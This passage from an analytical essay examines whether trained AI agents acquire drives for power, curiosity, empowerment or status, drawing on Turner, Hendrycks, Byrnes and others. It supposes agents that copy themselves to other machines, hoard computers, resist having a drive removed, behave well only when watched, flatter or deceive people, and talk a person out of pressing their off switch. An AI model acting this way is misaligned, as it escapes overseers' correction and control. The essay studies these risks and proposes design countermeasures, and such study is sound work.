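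Turner concludes that the agent will seek power for itself when it can. The last premise of the argument is "likely" in one version and has a "decent chance" of being true in another.

The first five premises are fairly safe if power includes things like passwords, money and rented computers. The argument depends mostly on the sixth. Turner supports it by pointing out that an agent gaining power for the user and an agent gaining power for itself take the same actions during training, so rewarding those actions might strengthen either motive. This shows that training might fail to remove the unwanted motive, but not that training would favour it over the intended one.

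Turner compares the process to a chatbot learning to flatter because people reward answers they approve of and flattery wins approval. The comparison is only partly convincing, because flattery can earn approval every time, while keeping power after a task has ended earns no reward in training unless it helps with a later task.

Training could more easily produce a habit of acquiring too much. Suppose that reserving a spare computer lowers an agent's reward by 1 unit but saves a task worth 100 units in 3% of cases. An agent that always reserves one gains 3 − 1 = 2 units per task on average, so training favours the habit. If the agent then moves to work where spare computers never help, it loses 1 unit per task, but it may well keep the habit unless it is trained further. This looks much like Turner's example of a weak preference for power, in which an agent buys slightly more computing time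 than it needs "just in case". In the stronger example, the agent copies itself to another machine and explains that this will serve the user better.

The writer Gwern Branwen replied that this is just instrumental behaviour. Competent people keep savings and buy insurance without knowing what will go wrong, and an agent that gave up whenever a machine failed would be useless. Turner answered that the agent as a whole would want power without any larger plan that required it. Turner predicted that agents would be easier to steer towards power than towards other goals, and that they would seek power in unfamiliar settings without any larger plan. These predictions don't settle the matter, because Branwen thought both were already true and would expect them of any flexible agent.

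The test used earlier for curiosity should distinguish between the two views. The experimenter credibly tells the agent that no more tasks are coming and that nobody will need the spare computer. A prudent agent should then give up the computer, whereas one that values power for itself should try to keep it. An agent acting only from habit might also keep it, but probably wouldn't go to much trouble to do so.

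The preference Turner describes is not exactly a drive as defined here, because training produces it and the agent need not receive any reward while it works. But if all of training counts as the outer loop and each deployment as a lifetime, the preference is present from the start of that lifetime, and whether it counts as a drive may not matter much to the people affected.

### Four steps from a selected drive to a dangerous one

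If an outer loop instead selects the reward function directly, dangerous power-seeking would require the search to favour a relevant drive. That drive would also have to last beyond early learning, extend from the training world to things like money and influence, and outweigh whatever else the agent cares about.

Only curiosity has reasonable evidence for the first step, and mainly in limited learners that live long enough to use what they find. Nobody seems to have let empowerment compete with other rewards in an evolutionary search. Simulated evolution has mostly produced tastes for specific resources, such as food. Good planners should need built-in drives less than poor planners do, which is mildly reassuring because good planners could do the most with a drive for power.

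The drives differ more at the second step. The curiosity that outer loops have selected tends to fade, and so do rewards for information gain. However, these results come from small worlds that an agent can learn completely. An agent with access to the internet and a laboratory would not run out of things to learn, so its reward for information gain might never fade. Rewards for control, possessions or rank do not fade unless someone builds in a limit.

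Whether a drive extends to a new setting depends on how the outer loop encoded it. A reward for picking up objects in a grid world does not reward an agent for increasing a bank balance. Empowerment carries over more easily because the agent calculates it from whatever it can sense and affect. If the agent can see and change an account balance, the calculation includes the balance without further learning. A short horizon for calculating empowerment limits this only partly, because an agent that plans for the long run can still work towards a state in which its short-run control is high.

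The last step can hold even if the drive is weaker than the reward for the task. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 100 for finishing its work and 0.1 for each extra computer it controls. It would never give up the task to gain a computer, but once the task is finished, the 100 is safe and the 0.1 determines what the agent does next. A penalty of 0.2 for taking a computer without permission would stop it if it expected to incur the penalty. Whether the drive leads to power-seeking therefore depends on how strong it is compared with the restraints on it at that moment, as in Thorstad's bank example.

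The four steps are not independent. A broad formula is more likely to help across many training worlds, so the search is more likely to select it. Because it is broad, it can also apply to things the designers never considered.

### How directly each drive calls for power

A curious agent values power only as a means to knowledge. It might want telescopes, computing time or freedom from interruption, but it could also be content with a library. Byrnes sees a danger in curiosity that does not depend on power, which is that whatever an AI finds interesting in itself can compete with what people need from it. He imagines an AI deciding whether to save him from a burning house while it is also curious about how people behave when they are on fire.

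Byrnes doubts that anyone will build advanced AI by a blind search over reward functions, although he thinks such a search would produce a curiosity reward if it worked. He expects people to write the reward function by hand and to include curiosity because learning in a complex environment seems to need it. He thinks curiosity makes an AI more capable but also harder to align.

Byrnes also thinks it might be possible to remove the curiosity drive later. A clever enough agent can seek information as a means to its other goals, much as a person reads a dull book because it will help with something they care about. One reader answered that situations change and an agent without curiosity would fail to keep up. Byrnes compared this to insisting that a chess program needs an inborn urge to protect its queen, when AlphaZero learned from play how much a queen is worth. The experiments with memory-based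 agents support him, since the agents learned to explore well with no curiosity reward. But a curiosity reward, or some other source of varied experience, may be necessary early on, as Byrnes suspects.

Empowerment is much closer to power itself. The table shows the difference between wanting options as a means and finding them rewarding in themselves. It compares the POWER formula, under the random rewards described above, to empowerment when each option leads to a distinct result.

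| Options within reach | Average success of an agent that wants options as a means | Reward of an agent with a drive for empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| 2 | 0.67 | 1.00 bits |
| 10 | 0.91 | 3.32 bits |
| 100 | 0.990 | 6.64 bits |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 9.97 bits |

Going from 100 options to 1,000 improves the first agent's prospects by less than 0.01, so it would risk or give up very little to get them. The second agent gains 3.32 bits, the same as it gained going from 10 to 100 and would gain from the next tenfold increase. A drive for empowerment therefore gives an agent a reason to keep acquiring options long after most ordinary goals would no longer give it one.

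For some goals, the benefit of extra options does not level off in this way. If only one outcome in a million would satisfy an agent, each extra option raises its chance of success by about the same amount until it has a great many options. Tarsney calls such agents hard to please, and they would seek extreme power purely as a means to their goals.

Drives for control can also bring agents into conflict, as when simulated agents that maximised their own empowerment ended up restraining weaker neighbours. But one agent can have power without taking it from others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any of them could decide the toppings, so each has complete power over the result. Conflict arises when the parties want different things and will not defer to each other.

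A drive for resources most plainly leads to power-seeking, and its danger depends on whether it has a ceiling, as hunger does. An agent rewarded for holding up to 10 units of energy has no use for an eleventh, except as insurance against losses, while one rewarded for every unit always has a reason to take more. Selection might well favour a ceiling, since large stocks can be useless or hard to guard, but only if the training worlds are small enough for agents to reach it.

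A drive for status is harder to judge because it depends on other minds. An agent that wants to dominate gains when other people lose standing. One that wants approval needs people who are free to give it, which could keep it from taking control of them, but it could also flatter or deceive them and hide conduct they would dislike. It is also unclear whose opinion would count. If an outer loop selected for rank among copies of the same program, the resulting drive might not extend to rank among humans.

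### Natural selection among AI systems

So far, researchers have run the outer loop. In 2023 Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued that competition between companies would act as another outer loop. AI systems differ, some are more successful than others, and developers copy their features. According to Hendrycks, these conditions are enough for natural selection, which usually favours selfish creatures and allows altruism only in special circumstances, such as among relatives or partners who return favours. He doubts that such circumstances will hold between humans and far more capable machines.

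In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI may meet the minimal conditions but reply that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. In the clearest biological cases, offspring inherit traits only from their parents, and variation arises blindly and mostly in small steps. AI developers borrow ideas from competitors, redesign whole systems at once and can partly predict what a change will do. The more developers use foresight to direct the process, the less reason there is to expect the traits that blind selection produces.

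Their preferred comparison is domestication. Breeding is also a competition in which only some animals reproduce, but because breeders selected for docility, the animals often became tamer. The companies that train AI can likewise select for obedience and harmlessness.

This is a good reply to the claim that selection must produce selfishness, but a breeder can select only for traits that can be observed. An AI that behaves well only when observed would still be selected. A market can also favour things that nobody in it wants, as in the simulated market where charging agents for each token ruined their accuracy. Boudry and Friederich do not claim that domestication makes AI safe. They agree with Hendrycks that the danger would be grave if superintelligent systems were ever to "go feral" by reproducing and competing without human supervision.

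*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay from 2026, goes further than Hendrycks. It argues that when agents compete and modify themselves in rich environments, selection favours those whose goals depend on intelligence and keeping options open. It therefore disputes that a superintelligence could keep improving itself while remaining devoted to something as trivial as paperclips. Such an agent would have to preserve the concept of a paperclip every time it revised its understanding of physics, protect that concept from changes that would make the agent more adaptable, and compete with rivals that have no such burden. Agents that first pursued intelligence and open options as means would then come to pursue them for their own sake.

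The essay considers the objection that a paperclip maximiser can pursue science and computing power now and make the paperclips later. It answers that motives must hold up under selection over a long period, so even a modest disadvantage matters. How quickly it matters depends on its size. If devotion to paperclips makes an agent reproduce 1% less than its rivals each generation, its numbers relative to theirs halve after about 69 generations. That is quick if AI systems copy themselves daily in open competition, but irrelevant if one system wins early and prevents further competition. The essay treats such an early victory as the most serious challenge to its view, though it argues that keeping that position would itself require ever more intelligence.

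A commenter objected that ants do extremely well without much intelligence, and that a world where programs can be copied easily might favour swarms of simple ones. The economic models of evolved preferences also pose a problem. In those models, inborn tastes make up for poor judgement, so turning means into ends is less of an advantage for very capable agents. The essay's main evidence comes from humans, whose urge to explore the next valley eventually led them to map the oldest light in the universe. This suggests that broad drives can extend very far from the setting that produced them, but people had those drives before they developed science.

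The essay explicitly denies that an intelligence-seeking AI would be kind to humans. If the essay is right, selection would make power-seeking agents more common, whatever values their designers began with.

### What designers can change

People who run an outer loop choose its fitness measure, list of rewards and environments, so they can make a drive for power less likely. They could leave rewards for control and possessions off the list, include many tasks in which extra resources are useless, and score agents on what they give back as well as on what they achieve. In the earlier example, raising the price of a spare computer from 1 unit to 5 would turn the average gain of 2 units per task into a loss of 2, and training would then discourage the habit.

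These choices help only in situations that the designers thought to include. Metoyer's evolved rewards, for example, failed in a world with a button that had been absent from the search. A search in worlds without money or people cannot select against wanting to control them. Leaving empowerment off the list would also not stop an agent from seeking power as a means to other goals. Omohundro expected capable systems to treat barriers as problems to solve, and an agent might do so whether or not it values power for its own sake.

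Designers can also make a bonus fade, as in the formula that Alet and colleagues' search selected, where the reward shifts from curiosity to the task as the agent ages. If this schedule is part of the reward function from the start, an agent that maximises its lifetime reward has no reason to resist the fading, because late curiosity already counts for little in that total. But deleting the curiosity reward from a finished agent changes its goals, which a capable planner would have a reason to prevent, by Omohundro's argument. Byrnes's suggestion of turning curiosity off once the AI is clever enough might run into this problem, since by then the AI would also be better at resisting.

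### Rewarding an agent for people's empowerment

A more ambitious proposal is to reward an agent for increasing a person's empowerment instead of its own. The agent then doesn't need to know what the person wants, because opening doors and clearing obstacles is useful for many purposes. Turner and colleagues cite several experiments from 2016 to 2020 in which agents that maximised a human player's empowerment behaved helpfully, and one in which an agent that minimised it became an effective opponent. In one of the helpful cases, Yuqing Du and colleagues used the idea to help people land a simulated spacecraft. The linked pendulums described earlier fit the same pattern when one acted to increase the other's empowerment.

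In 2025 Evan Ellis and colleagues applied the idea to language models that help people write code. Their assistant fills in the predictable part of a program and then stops, leaving the next real decision to the programmer. Participants in a small user study usually preferred it to a more conventional assistant.

Under the proposal, a helper that empowers one person can disempower another. Suppose a cart in a hospital corridor limits Alice to 3 positions, and the helper pushes it into Bob's doorway. Alice can now reach 5 positions, a gain of 0.74 bits, while Bob goes from 5 positions to 1, a loss of 2.32 bits. A helper rewarded only for Alice's empowerment would do this every time. In 2025 Claire Yang and colleagues found the same effect in simulated grid worlds, where agents trained to empower one person could greatly reduce another's influence and reward. Rewarding the agent for both people's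 empowerment lessened the harm, but the person being assisted then did less well.

Another failure arises because the empowerment formula counts distinguishable outcomes regardless of whether they matter to anyone. Opening a door that doubles the number of places a person can reach adds 1 bit, while giving them a panel of lights with 1,024 settings adds up to 10 bits. A helper rewarded for the person's empowerment might therefore leave the door shut and build the panel. This is the Dreamland problem with a person in place of the agent, and fixing it requires some knowledge of which differences matter to people. The proposal was attractive because it seemed not to need this knowledge.

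People also sometimes want fewer options. Someone who goes to sleep, signs a contract or promises to stay gives up control for a while, and a helper that valued only their control would try to prevent it. Such a helper would also have a reason to leave its off switch within the person's reach, since being able to press it gives them one more option. But if the person can do less without the helper, it would also have a reason to talk them out of pressing it.
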